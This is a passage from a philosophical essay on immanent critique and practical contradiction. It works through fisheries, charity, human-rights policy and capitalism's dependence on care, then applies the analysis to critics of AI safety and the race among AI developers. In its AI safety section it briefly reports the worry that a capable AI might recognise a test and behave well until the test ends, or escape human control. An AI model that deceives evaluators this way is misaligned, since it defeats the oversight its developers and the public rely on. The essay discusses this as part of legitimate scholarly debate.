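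A group of agents need not itself be an agent. Suppose forty fishing boats work the same waters, and each skipper catches as much as he can. After some years, hardly any fish are left. No skipper has acted incoherently, because the others would have caught his share if he had stayed in port. The fleet has destroyed the stock it depends on, but it has no aims and makes no decisions, so a critic who calls it irrational is open to Fraser's objection. She would do better to say that the way they fish is ruining the skippers and their families. If the skippers then form an association to protect the stock, and it sets quotas higher than the stock can sustain, she can also charge the association with defeating its own aim.

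## What must a critic show to prove a built-in contradiction and not hypocrisy?

The fishing association that set its quotas too high may have defeated its own aim, or its members may never have cared about the fish. A critic can prove hypocrisy just by showing that the members were insincere. To prove a built-in contradiction, she must show that sincere members would have got the same result and could not have prevented it without changing the norm or the practice.

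### What a charge of hypocrisy proves

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020), one long-standing tradition sees hypocrites as pretenders who try to mislead or manipulate others by advocating principles they are not committed to. A second tradition sees them as people who make exceptions of themselves. A health minister who sincerely tells everyone to stay at home in an epidemic, but thinks her own weekend trip is an exception, is a hypocrite only in the second sense.

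People can say one thing and do another without being hypocrites. Isserow and Klein (2017), in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, point out that people change their minds, and that someone who praises a diet for weeks and then gives in to chocolate cake may only be weak-willed. They define hypocrites as people whose conduct matches their judgements so poorly that it undermines their claim to moral authority.

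*Hypocrisy* (2021), a course handout, sets out the philosopher R. Jay Wallace's more detailed account of how hypocrites lose the standing to blame. Suppose a man who cheats on his taxes blames his neighbour for doing the same. His listeners assume he would keep quiet if he were in no position to criticise, so he misleads them about himself. His indignation also suggests that he cares about honesty, while his conduct suggests that he does not. Wallace thinks this inconsistency alone can't explain why we find hypocrisy so offensive. He adds that anyone who blames others commits themselves to examining their own conduct, which the tax cheat has failed to do. Everyone has an interest in avoiding other people's condemnation, and the cheat behaves as though his own interest counted for more than his neighbour's. He therefore denies that they are equals, and so lacks the standing to blame.

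According to the handout, Wallace does not explain how merely voicing a criticism creates such a commitment. But even if his argument succeeds, its conclusion is about the cheat, and the neighbour still owes the tax.

O'Brien and Whelan (2022) make this point about public debate in *Hypocrisy in Politics*. They cite an Oxford student who campaigned for the removal of a statue of Cecil Rhodes while holding a Rhodes scholarship. Some opponents treated the scholarship as a reason to keep the statue, although the case for removing it does not depend on who pays the student's fees. O'Brien and Whelan concede that hypocrisy may show that what a person advocates is difficult. If nearly everyone who professes a norm breaks it, a critic has some reason to ask whether anybody could keep it. She would still have to study the norm itself to find out, because more examples of hypocrisy would not settle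 the question.

### Why people dislike hypocrites

Experiments by the psychologist Jillian Jordan and three colleagues at Yale suggest that people mind the deception in hypocrisy more than the inconsistency. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), they argue that people who condemn bad behaviour signal that they behave well themselves, and that hypocrites are disliked because their signal is false.

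The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* explains that the researchers' first study, with 619 participants, used four stories about possible wrongdoing. In one, a member of a track team took performance-enhancing drugs, and in another, a student cheated on a take-home chemistry exam. The researchers varied whether the character being judged condemned the wrongdoing and whether participants learned how that character behaved. Condemnation improved participants' opinion of the character only when they did not know how the character behaved. In a second study, characters who condemned the wrongdoing made a better impression than characters who said outright that they did not do it.

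In the third study, 451 participants judged characters who did something wrong, such as downloading music illegally, after condemning it, denying that they did it, or saying nothing about it. On a sliding scale, the average rating was about 32 for the hypocrites, 36 for the liars and 45 for those who had said nothing. The gap between hypocrites and liars was small, and a replication with 338 participants did not clearly find it, though that sample was too small to rule it out.

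The fourth study introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted that they sometimes did it. Participants thought no worse of them than of people who did the same thing and condemned nobody. In the last study, participants were not as forgiving of hypocrites who admitted to a different but equally serious wrong, so the honest hypocrites' confession helped them because it corrected the false impression.

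The honest hypocrites' conduct conflicted with their stated values as much as anyone's, and people forgave them. The hypocrites were individuals in short stories, and people may judge governments and firms differently. But if they judge them the same way, public anger is a poor guide to practical contradictions. The employers and parents in the merit society send no false signals, so nobody would have much reason to be angry with them. An organisation could also win over its critics by admitting its failures, without removing the cause.

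### An easy weapon

In *Ordinary Vices* (1984), the political theorist Judith Shklar warned that people fall back on charges of hypocrisy when they share no moral ground with their opponents. *Judith Shklar on hypocrisy* (Nyhan, 2005) quotes her example of hawks and doves arguing about a war. The dove cannot convince the hawk that the war is wrong, so he says the hawk's talk of military necessity conceals his party's economic and political interests. The hawk replies that the dove is a moral show-off covering up a private weakness. Each accuses the other of failing to live up to his own standard, because "the contempt for hypocrisy is the only common ground that remains."

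People can also accuse others of hypocrisy to defend themselves. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* proposes that people are most likely to point out others' inconsistencies when they want to dismiss a threat to themselves, such as an attempt to control them.

Critics who look for contradictions face a similar temptation, because they too hope to criticise people without first convincing them of new values. Any large society has so many norms and failures that an ingenious critic could pair almost any failure with some norm and call the result a contradiction. A useful test must therefore rule out some of these allegations.

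### Six conditions

No single author gives the following test, but each condition in it has a source.

1. The norm operates in the practice and is not decoration. Jaeggi requires this when she says that the norm must be effective, and Stahl when he asks how a norm can exist in a practice at all.
2. The practice depends on the norm. Jaeggi asks for constitutive norms, and Nancy Fraser for faults with roots in the structure of the social order.
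3. People violate the norm as a result of following it, not of ignoring it. This is how Rachel Fraser defines a structurally self-undermining norm.
4. The critic can name a mechanism that would produce the violation even if everyone were sincere. Marx demanded an explanation of this kind, and he made the employer in his example honest.
5. No repair that leaves both the norm and the practice intact would remove the violation. Rachel Fraser's internal critic thinks that such a repair is possible, and her immanent critic denies it.
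6. The failure gives participants a reason to change, and some indication of how. Stahl asks why anyone should care about the norm, and Hegel's determinate negation is supposed to show what should come next.

Rawls once found a fault of this kind in his own work. *A Theory of Justice* described a society whose members all support its principles on the same philosophical grounds. He later concluded that people who live under free institutions will reasonably arrive at different religions and philosophies, so the society's own freedoms would undermine the agreement it relied on. In a passage that Rachel Fraser quotes, he says that such a society cannot realise its principles even "under the best of foreseeable conditions." It would fail even if none of its members cheated. Rawls adopted the remedy this failure suggested. He kept the freedoms and asked only that citizens with different philosophies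 be able to support the same principles, each for their own reasons.

Rawls could show this by argument alone because he had designed the society. A critic of an existing practice also needs evidence, above all to show that no repair would work. She cannot examine every possible reform, but she can explain why a class of them would fail, as Hegel tried to do with remedies for unemployment. She can also challenge defenders of the practice to name a reform that would succeed.

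The critic needs less certainty about what should replace the norm. Rachel Fraser doubts that anyone can fully specify how a critic gets from a defective norm to a better one. But a critic who can explain why some reforms would fail gives the participants some guidance, even if several other changes remain open to them.

### Failures that look like contradictions

Suppose a charity sends grain to a poor farming district and promises to help until the farmers can feed themselves. Ten years later, the district needs more grain than ever. This result conflicts with the promise, but a critic can't tell from the conflict alone what went wrong.

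The directors may be hypocrites. Perhaps they have quietly discouraged the farmers from planting because hunger brings in donations. In that case, honest directors could keep the promise.

Or there may have been a drought, and the directors used money set aside for irrigation to feed people immediately. Rachel Fraser does not count such a trade-off between two goals as incoherent. A critic can recognise a trade-off by asking what the directors gained in exchange, and whether a bigger budget would have let them do both.

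If the charity's lorries brought in a crop disease, the failure is an unlucky side effect that cleaner lorries would have prevented. Even an entirely predictable side effect need not contradict anything. Climbers who wear away a mountain path don't undermine any norm of climbing, unless those norms include leaving the mountain as they found it.

The directors may also have changed their minds. Suppose they decided that the land could never support so many people and announced that they would feed the district permanently. Their old brochures would conflict with their new policy, but they would not hold both views at once. The critic should still ask why they changed their minds, because they may have discovered that their first policy was self-defeating.

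Suppose six charities work in the district and all know that free grain is ruining the farmers, but any charity that stopped sending it would lose its donors to the other five. This is a collective action problem, in which each does what is best for itself given what the others do, and all end up with a result none wants. A binding agreement would solve it, and every charity could carry on helping. The problem would become a contradiction only if something in charitable work itself prevented such an agreement or kept undoing it.

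A critic who alleges a contradiction would argue that the free grain itself causes the harm. It lowers the market price, so farmers can't sell their crop and plant less, and the next year the district needs more free grain. More sincere directors would make the problem worse because they would send more grain. A bigger budget would also make it worse, though it would have eased the trade-off.

If prices fell that far, the critic has shown that the charity violates its norm by following it. But the charity could buy grain from local farmers instead. If the practice is giving away imported grain, this reform would end it, so the critic has found a contradiction. If the practice is helping hungry people, it would survive the reform, and she has found only a bad method.

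Critics can therefore make a contradiction easier to prove by describing the practice narrowly, and defenders can make it disappear by describing it broadly. To avoid this, the critic should settle on a description before she considers repairs, and base it on what participants would regard as giving up the practice. The charity's staff, for example, would be unlikely to say that changing suppliers meant abandoning their work.

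### A state that preaches human rights

In Stahl's example of a country whose foreign-policy makers profess support for human rights but ignore them abroad, the norm may not operate at all. A critic could test this by checking whether officials who arm a torturer have to answer to their colleagues for it. The norm has at least some legal force in the United States, where the law since 1997 has barred aid to foreign security units if there is credible information that they have committed gross abuses, though critics complain that officials seldom enforce this against close allies.

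Even if the norm does operate, Stahl's country does not have a built-in contradiction. Foreign policy does not depend on a norm of human rights, since states made wars and treaties for centuries without one. Another reason is that the country violates rights by ignoring its norm. If it stopped arming the torturer, it would be following the norm and still have a foreign policy.

The officials need not be hypocrites either. In 1977, President Carter's government cut military aid to Argentina because of its human rights abuses but continued to arm the Shah of Iran, a more important ally. This looks like a trade-off, and it shows that a government can act on the norm when it has little enough to lose by doing so.

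If the officials are hypocrites, then on Wallace's argument they may not blame others but may still urge them to do better. He thinks that someone who flies may still say "let's not fly, it's bad for the environment." Likewise, a state that mistreats prisoners could urge every state, including itself, to stop, but it would have no standing to condemn its neighbour.

The state could also end its hypocrisy by no longer professing human rights. O'Brien and Whelan think this would be significantly worse than the present hypocrisy of many democracies, because professed ideals give people a standard to hold their governments to and a vocabulary for demanding change.

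States that do act on the norm provide a better candidate for a contradiction. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argues that when powerful states promise to rescue people from atrocities, they encourage vulnerable groups to rebel in the hope of rescue, and governments then respond with atrocities that would not otherwise have happened. On this account, a more sincere and believable promise does more harm. Other scholars doubt that many rebels reason this way. As a remedy, Kuperman proposes that states refuse to intervene in ways that help rebels unless the government's retaliation is grossly disproportionate. If that rule would work, states could keep protecting human rights abroad, and the contradiction would not be built in.

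### Does capitalism wear out the care it depends on?

Nancy Fraser's 2016 argument about care is the stronger of the two cases. Employers need people who are fit to work, and somebody has to give birth to them, feed them, raise them and look after them when they are ill. Nancy Fraser calls this work social reproduction. Women have done most of it without pay, so it has cost employers little. But firms that pursue profit without limit want longer hours from more members of each household and lower taxes, so families have less time for care and governments have less money for it. If care deteriorates far enough, there will be too few capable workers and profits will fall. As Rachel Fraser restates the argument, a society that follows the norm of accumulating capital ends up failing by that norm.

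The norm of making a profit has real force, since shareholders rebuke managers who neglect it and managers generally accept the rebuke. It is also hard to imagine capitalism without this norm. The mechanism doesn't require anyone to be wicked, because an employer who generously pays for long parental leave has costs that her rivals avoid. It is less clear that capitalism contains a norm of *unlimited* accumulation, since hardly anyone thinks that a woman content with one café ought to open a second.

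Some vivid evidence comes from the Lancashire cotton mills. Mothers there often returned to work soon after giving birth and left their babies with minders, who quietened them with Godfrey's Cordial, a syrup containing opium. In the 1860s, the American Civil War cut off the supply of cotton and the mills stopped. Edward Smith, a physician sent by the government to investigate, reported that mothers now had time to breastfeed. Marx cites his report in *Capital*. Although the families had lost their wages, their babies were better off in this respect.

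Smith's report suggests that mill work damaged care, but Nancy Fraser also needs to show that this damage reduced profits. The mill owners could recruit workers from the countryside and from Ireland, so they did not have to depend on the children of their existing workers.

More recent evidence is mixed. Giulia Dotti Sani and Judith Treas compared time diaries from eleven Western countries and found that mothers spent about twice as long on childcare each day in 2012 as in 1965, and fathers more than three times as long. That does not fit a general decline in care for children, though the parents may be exhausted, and the diaries contain little information about care for the old and the sick. Birth rates fit Nancy Fraser's account better. In South Korea, where people work long hours, they had fallen to about 0.7 children per woman by 2023. But socialist Cuba's birth rate has also been too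 low to maintain its population since the late 1970s, and many people may want smaller families.

The main objection is that governments can repair the damage by limiting working hours and paying for care. In 1847, Parliament limited women and young people in British textile mills to ten hours a day. The economist Nassau Senior had warned that mills earned their entire net profit in the last hour, yet the industry kept growing. Sweden today gives parents more than a year of paid leave to share and subsidises nurseries, and its firms still make profits.

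But public provision can help employers without helping children. In 1997, Quebec began offering childcare places at five dollars a day. The economists Michael Baker, Jonathan Gruber and Kevin Milligan found that many more mothers took paid jobs, but also that children became more aggressive and were ill more often. Better nurseries might avoid this, but they would cost more.

Nancy Fraser argues that government support for care did not last. In her account, the welfare states of the mid-twentieth century eased the problem until firms moved production abroad, governments cut services, and households came to need two earners. Families who could afford it then hired migrant women, who had to leave their own children with relatives, so the shortage of care moved to poorer countries. If this is right, the pursuit of profit keeps undoing the remedies, which would make the problem a contradiction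 and not just a collective action problem among employers.

The record supports her only in part. Governments have cut some services, but public social spending in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, averages about a fifth of national income, a larger share than in 1980. Much of the increase has gone on pensions and health care for ageing populations, so it doesn't show that parents get more help. But Sweden has kept its nurseries even though firms have been able to move capital abroad fairly freely for decades. The argument about the migration of carers is harder to answer, because a country that relieves its own shortage by recruiting mothers from the Philippines has not solved the problem for capitalism as a whole.

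As with the charity, whether the contradiction is built in depends largely on how we describe the practice. If capitalism means accumulation without limit, a country like Sweden that taxes profits to pay for nurseries has already changed the norm, and Nancy Fraser can cite the nurseries as proof of her point. But then Sweden is not fully capitalist, and her argument applies to fewer countries than she intends. If capitalism means that private firms hire workers to make a profit, Sweden is still capitalist even with its nurseries.

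Her argument gives parents and carers a reason to want change, and it is also a reason for employers to pay more of the cost of the care they rely on. She thinks that adjusting policy cannot work and that only a "deep structural transformation" will, but the evidence from countries that have adjusted policy a great deal does not yet support this.

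## Which critics of AI safety judge it by outside standards, and which by its own?

Most critics of AI safety judge it by both outside standards and its own. They condemn its origins and priorities by principles that people in the field need not share, but they condemn its methods and omissions by principles that those people profess. When critics use the field's own principles, they usually ask people in the field to do what they say they do, so the criticism is internal rather than immanent.

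AI safety is the research, policy work and company practice aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape human control and destroy humanity. In 2016, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such fears into engineering tasks, such as supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check. Researchers now also study how AI models work internally and try to make them misbehave. The largest developers publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards they will add if a model acquires them.

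Many critics of AI safety come from AI ethics, a neighbouring field that deals with harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from the two fields and found that 83 per cent of collaborations between authors stayed within one field. A critic from AI ethics can still judge AI safety by AI safety's own standards.

AI safety's own standard is harder to identify. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025) distinguishes the concept people think they are using from the one that guides their decisions. Many safety researchers would say that their field tries to prevent all kinds of harm from AI systems. Yet they often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal and reserve the name "AI safety" for work on future catastrophes.

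### Descent from eugenics

The best-known attack on this way of thinking is *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They mainly criticize the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task, but they also criticize the people who want to make AGI safe. "TESCREAL" stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to surpass the limits of the human body and mind. Longtermists think our actions matter mostly for their effects on the far future, when most of the people who will ever exist may live.

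Gebru and Torres argue that the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century." In Truthdig's public conversation *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the early eugenicists, who wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children, also developed transhumanism. There is good evidence for this connection. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

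This criticism is external because its standard, that eugenics was wrong, can be justified without relying on anything in AI safety. Most safety researchers would accept that standard but deny that it condemns them, because a good idea can have bad origins. For example, Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered the statistical method of correlation, which researchers now use to study racial inequality. As Rachel Fraser says of critique in general, showing that our norms are products of history is not enough.

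Gebru and Torres therefore need to link the past to the present. They say that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI" and lead it to build systems that harm marginalised groups. Part of Torres's evidence is that leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of a notorious book on intelligence, class and race. Torres also mentions a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, in which it is supposedly better for one person to suffer fifty years of torture than for an unimaginable number of people to get an eyelash in their eye.

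Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* replies that moral philosophers constantly discuss repugnant cases, such as whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire, to find where our principles conflict with our intuitions. This answers the example about torture well, but approving citations of Murray would need a different defence. Even if the attitudes are as common as Gebru and Torres say, the field could get rid of them and still try to prevent disasters.

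### Testing a system that could do anything

Gebru and Torres's other main argument does not depend on any link between AI and eugenics. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they contrast AGI with systems built for specific applications, which engineers can evaluate by "standard engineering principles". They say a system with no defined scope "cannot be appropriately tested for safety."

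To test a lift, engineers need to know how much it will carry, how fast and how high. They can then overload it and see whether the brakes hold. But if a system is supposed to do whatever anyone asks, wherever they are, no list of tests can cover its use. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying "vehicles" in general. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks instead of AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likewise calls for researchers to be more specific about their engineering and social goals.

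AI companies can hardly dismiss this standard as external, because they test their models before release and cite the results as a reason to trust them. They could reply that customers can test a general model for each particular use, as a hospital might before letting one summarise patients' notes. Such a test would support using the model in that hospital, but it would not show that releasing the model to everyone for every purpose was safe.

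Some safety researchers have gone further than Gebru and Torres. In *Science* in 2024, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and two colleagues warned of AI systems that plan far ahead and "that cannot be safely tested." Such a system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, while a test that gave it a real opportunity to do harm would itself be dangerous. The researchers proposed that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable systems of this kind.

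If these arguments are right, nobody can yet keep the promise of safe AGI. That is a serious fault, but not a practical contradiction. To establish a practical contradiction in AI safety, a critic would have to show that efforts to make AI safe make it more dangerous.

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) accepts that AI threatens humanity's existence but claims that, under certain assumptions, safety measures are "actively dangerous." Good boots only make things worse for a climber who is bound to fall, because they let her climb higher first. In the same way, if AI is bound to fail, measures that postpone the failure give AI time to become more powerful first. The paper judges AI safety entirely by its own aim. Its weak point is the assumption that failure is certain, because a climber's equipment can also prevent a fall or catch her if she slips. The more familiar charge that safety-minded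 firms fuel a race to build AI does not depend on that assumption.

### What is a safety case?

Besides their two main arguments, Gebru and Torres accuse the AGI movement of hypocrisy. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they say the movement uses the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability." Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, explain in more detail how a company could use a word to do this.

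In safety engineering, somebody decides how much risk to tolerate, and engineers then have to show that a system stays within that limit. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths per million people a year, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Engineers set similar limits for individual safety devices. Under the strictest of four common grades, a device may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and under the loosest, once in ten.

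A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework for its most advanced models uses a safety case to set a target. They say a proper safety case shows that a system meets a target people have already justified. They also criticise proposals for developers to argue that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what counts as one or how small the chance must be. They call such changes of meaning "safety revisionism".

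### Does a borrowed word bring its norms with it?

Khlaaf and Myers West reveal their standard most clearly when discussing the armed forces. They write that when AI developers offer the military a "safety case", the term "signals an alignment with established military standards", which the developers' frameworks do not meet.

A word does not always carry the norms of its original practice. Programmers who talk about computer viruses owe nothing to medicine, and people talked about safety long before there were safety engineers. But someone who uses a term is bound by its usual meaning when he knows that his audience relies on it. If a carpenter sells a hospital a "fire door", the hospital will assume that the door can hold back a fire for a certain time, and the carpenter can't excuse himself by saying that he uses the term differently. A defence official who receives a "safety case" also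 relies on the usual meaning, whereas someone reading a machine-learning paper that carefully redefines the term does not.

Stahl's account of unstated norms suggests that we can also tell whether AI developers have adopted the norms of safety engineering by how they respond to a rebuke. If they answer an engineer's objection by improving their argument, they have accepted that the engineer was entitled to object. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, who describe their approach as inspired by safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West mention other researchers who have tried to make safety arguments about general AI models easier to verify.

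Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because this would exclude theoretical work on why an intelligent system might seek power, and because traditional engineers have never dealt with anything like the harm an autonomous AI could do. That is a good reason to add new methods, but it does not entitle anyone to use the term "safety case" for a weaker guarantee. Developers could also say that nobody can calculate the odds of a disaster that has never happened. Nuclear engineers faced that problem before there had been any serious accidents at commercial reactors, and they estimated the odds by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and human operators. Nobody yet knows how to divide a large AI model into parts in this way, which explains why developers have no such estimate but does not justify calling what they have a safety case.

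The change of meaning can also damage the original practice. In 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would be won by building things such as reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety." Khlaaf and Myers West point out that power plants are reliable because of the discipline he was dismissing.

Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism is internal as far as it concerns the word, and developers could satisfy it by meeting the engineers' thresholds or by renaming their documents. They also object that technologists are deciding for everyone else how many deaths are acceptable, and renaming the documents would not answer that. They think this decision belongs to democratic institutions, and cite Starr's view that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with estimating the risk. That principle would apply even to a company that had never mentioned safety, so companies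 have to answer it on its merits.

### Whose humanity?

Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, also use two standards. One comes from the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that the modern West treats the white middle-class man as if he were humanity itself, and has defined Black and Indigenous people as less than human. Silva and Oduro think AI safety inherits this picture when it decides whose suffering is a catastrophe and whose is merely bias. They conclude that "a just technological future depends on confronting anti-Blackness directly", which is a demand of racial justice that applies regardless of what AI safety has promised.

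They also judge AI safety by its own promise, objecting that it "claims to protect humanity" but leaves out the harms that Black communities suffer. To measure this, they had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on safety, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11 per cent mentioned any harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the papers on ethics.

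The zero is less surprising than it looks, because Silva and Oduro told the models to count work on social bias as ethics unless the paper treated bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. They acknowledge this and say that they do not rest their argument on it. They also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers about race in either field, and only three described racial harm in terms of safety. This result does not depend on how the models sorted the papers. But nearly all 254 papers belong to AI ethics, so it also reflects how researchers outside AI safety describe their own work.

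A defender could say that human extinction would kill Black people too, so a field that prevents it protects everyone. This seems a fair reply to the complaint that safety researchers ignore biased hiring software, just as a flood authority that promises to protect a town has not promised to stop burglaries there. The reply would not be fair if the authority's flood wall directed the water into one part of town, and Silva and Oduro give an example of protection that does this kind of harm. Several papers found that filters and training meant to stop AI models from producing abusive language harm speakers of African American English, whose ordinary speech the filters can mistake for abuse. People who want harmless models have to care about this by their own standard. But a filter trained on better examples might tell dialect from abuse, so the example probably fails the six-part test's condition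 that no repair would work.

Developers' safety frameworks could also cover more than they do. Most contain no threshold for discrimination, but NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Other companies could add discrimination to their frameworks without changing what makes them safety frameworks.

Some people in AI safety defend its priorities by appealing to the size of the danger. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter." They report that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI, scheming by AI systems, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risks. That is very few if the threat of catastrophe is supposed to justify neglecting everything else. However, the count leaves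 out preprints and company reports, where developers publish many of their tests for dangerous abilities. The 28 also exclude 761 papers on the inner workings of models, although some researchers do this work to detect deception.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a more modest defence than Tegmark's. It deals only with severe risks, because "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild" before deciding what to do, and it says that other risks matter too. This division of labour is reasonable if somebody else has the means to address those other risks. Critics reply that the focus on extinction diverts money, talent and attention from people AI is already harming, an objection Roytburg and Miller call the Distraction Argument. Silva and Oduro's figures give this only limited support. Safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all papers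 while ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, although at the technical conferences alone ethics fell to about 4 per cent in 2025. These figures do not measure where the money or the attention of governments went.

A critique can be external and still be right. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported that a widely used American health algorithm referred Black patients for extra care less often than white patients who were equally ill. This was unjust whether or not anyone in AI safety had promised to prevent it. A critic who says so can't rely on the field's promises and has to defend racial equality herself, which is not hard to do.

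### A critique from the Frankfurt School tradition

*Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (Berry, 2025) applies critical theory to AI and capitalism, a broader subject than AI safety. In one of its examples, people use software to produce endless background music and bots to play it, so that streaming services such as Spotify pay them for tracks nobody hears. By one estimate, up to a tenth of all streams in 2021 may have been artificial. Paying per play is supposed to reward music that people want to listen to, so paying for these tracks resembles a practical contradiction. However, a service that could reliably detect bots would remove it.

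Berry's broader aim is to redirect computing "toward human flourishing, not just instrumental rationality." Instrumental rationality is close to what Horkheimer called subjective reason, which can find means but cannot judge ends. A critic could raise the same worry about "alignment", the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what people want. An AI system aligned with the mill owner's wishes would organise the spinners' shifts to suit him. Whether this criticism is external depends on what "alignment" means. Some researchers mean only obedience to the operator, but others, including the philosopher Iason Gabriel at Google DeepMind, have asked whose values a system should serve, and the critic could judge the field by how well it addresses that question.

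Critics could also use the Frankfurt School's idea of ideology against AI safety. A belief is ideology, in the sense used here, only if the domination it supports also produces it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists ways in which talk of human extinction benefits technology companies. It makes their products seem powerful, gives their executives influence over regulators, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. But Torres, a former longtermist, remembers when people in the movement struggled to get anyone powerful to take the danger seriously, so the belief existed before the large companies had much use for it. The companies may have helped to spread it since, and if so, people have a reason to check the evidence for it again, though it could still be true.

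### The concept and its conceptions

Bristow and colleagues answer the charge about eugenics with a distinction from Rawls. People can share the general concept of justice while holding different conceptions of what it requires. Similarly, the idea of making AI safe is a concept, and the belief that AGI will and should transform human history belongs to one conception of it. Bristow and colleagues think Gebru and Torres have criticised this conception, and that others could develop a better one. They accept that a field can have objectionable origins and still develop in a valuable direction.

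This reply works well against the argument from origins. Someone can reject every part of the TESCREAL bundle and still want to stop a chatbot from helping terrorists make a pathogen. Torres likewise rejects longtermism while calling themself a passionate advocate of long-term thinking. The reply is weaker against the argument about testing, because anyone whose conception of AI safety includes building AGI still has to say how they would test it.

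Defenders of AI safety could also abuse the distinction between concept and conception. They could answer any criticism by saying that the fault lies in one conception of AI safety and not in the concept itself, much as the charity's defenders could remove a contradiction by describing its work more broadly. But institutes hire people and companies write frameworks according to a particular conception. If one conception guides most of the work, a critic can fairly treat it as the practice.

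Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge AI safety by its own standards when they compare what safety researchers say their field is for with what they count as part of it. They want the field to follow the broad definition that many of its members already accept. Researchers would then rank projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and companies would no longer have separate teams for ethics and safety. Work on catastrophes would keep its priority only if it proved the best way to reduce harm, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini doubt. They argue that a field organised this way would prevent more harm than one that excluded some harms in advance.

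That would be almost certain if researchers could tell whether a study of biased lending or one of deceptive AI would do more good. Since they usually can't, a field may do better work by keeping its task narrow, just as a heart clinic treats its patients without weighing each against those in the burns unit. Silva and Oduro would presumably welcome closer cooperation, but they warn against using their findings to absorb research on race into AI safety on AI safety's existing terms.

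## Does building advanced AI in order to make it safe defeat its own purpose?

Building advanced AI in order to make it safe may weaken the precautions that were the reason for building it, but critics have not shown that it must. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, both began with the aim of making AI safe, and each added a competitor to a race it feared. If competition makes developers less careful, these companies have helped cause what they set out to prevent. Of the criticisms of AI safety, this one comes closest to a charge of practical contradiction, because the alleged harm comes from what companies do for the sake of safety.

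### The case for joining the race

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It would consider the mission fulfilled if it only helped others achieve this, but it says it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also fears that the last stage of development will become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." It therefore promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that shares its values if that project comes close to building AGI first. This would typically happen once the project had a better than even chance of succeeding within two years.

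In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Claude models should behave, the AI company Anthropic acknowledges that it is developing what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It denies that this is a contradiction and calls it "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be at the frontier rather than "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety."

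The companies give two further reasons for building the most advanced models themselves. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that the company's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. Anthropic hopes to start what it calls a "race to the top", in which developers compete to have better safeguards.

The norm here is roughly that whoever builds the most advanced AI should take enough care to avoid a catastrophe, even if this slows them down. The practice is building such AI to serve that norm. A critic can argue that a company that enters the race out of concern for safety becomes one more competitor. Its models draw money and talent into the field, and its rivals hurry to keep up. It then has to hurry too, because if it falls behind, it can no longer study the most advanced models or influence the companies that build them. Eventually all the developers,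 including the careful one, take less care than they would have without it.

### Does the norm have any force?

There is some evidence that the companies' concern for safety is more than advertising. If it were only advertising, the critic would have found hypocrisy. Anthropic has revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, several times since 2023. Anthropic (2026) says that the policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that the company put stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025.

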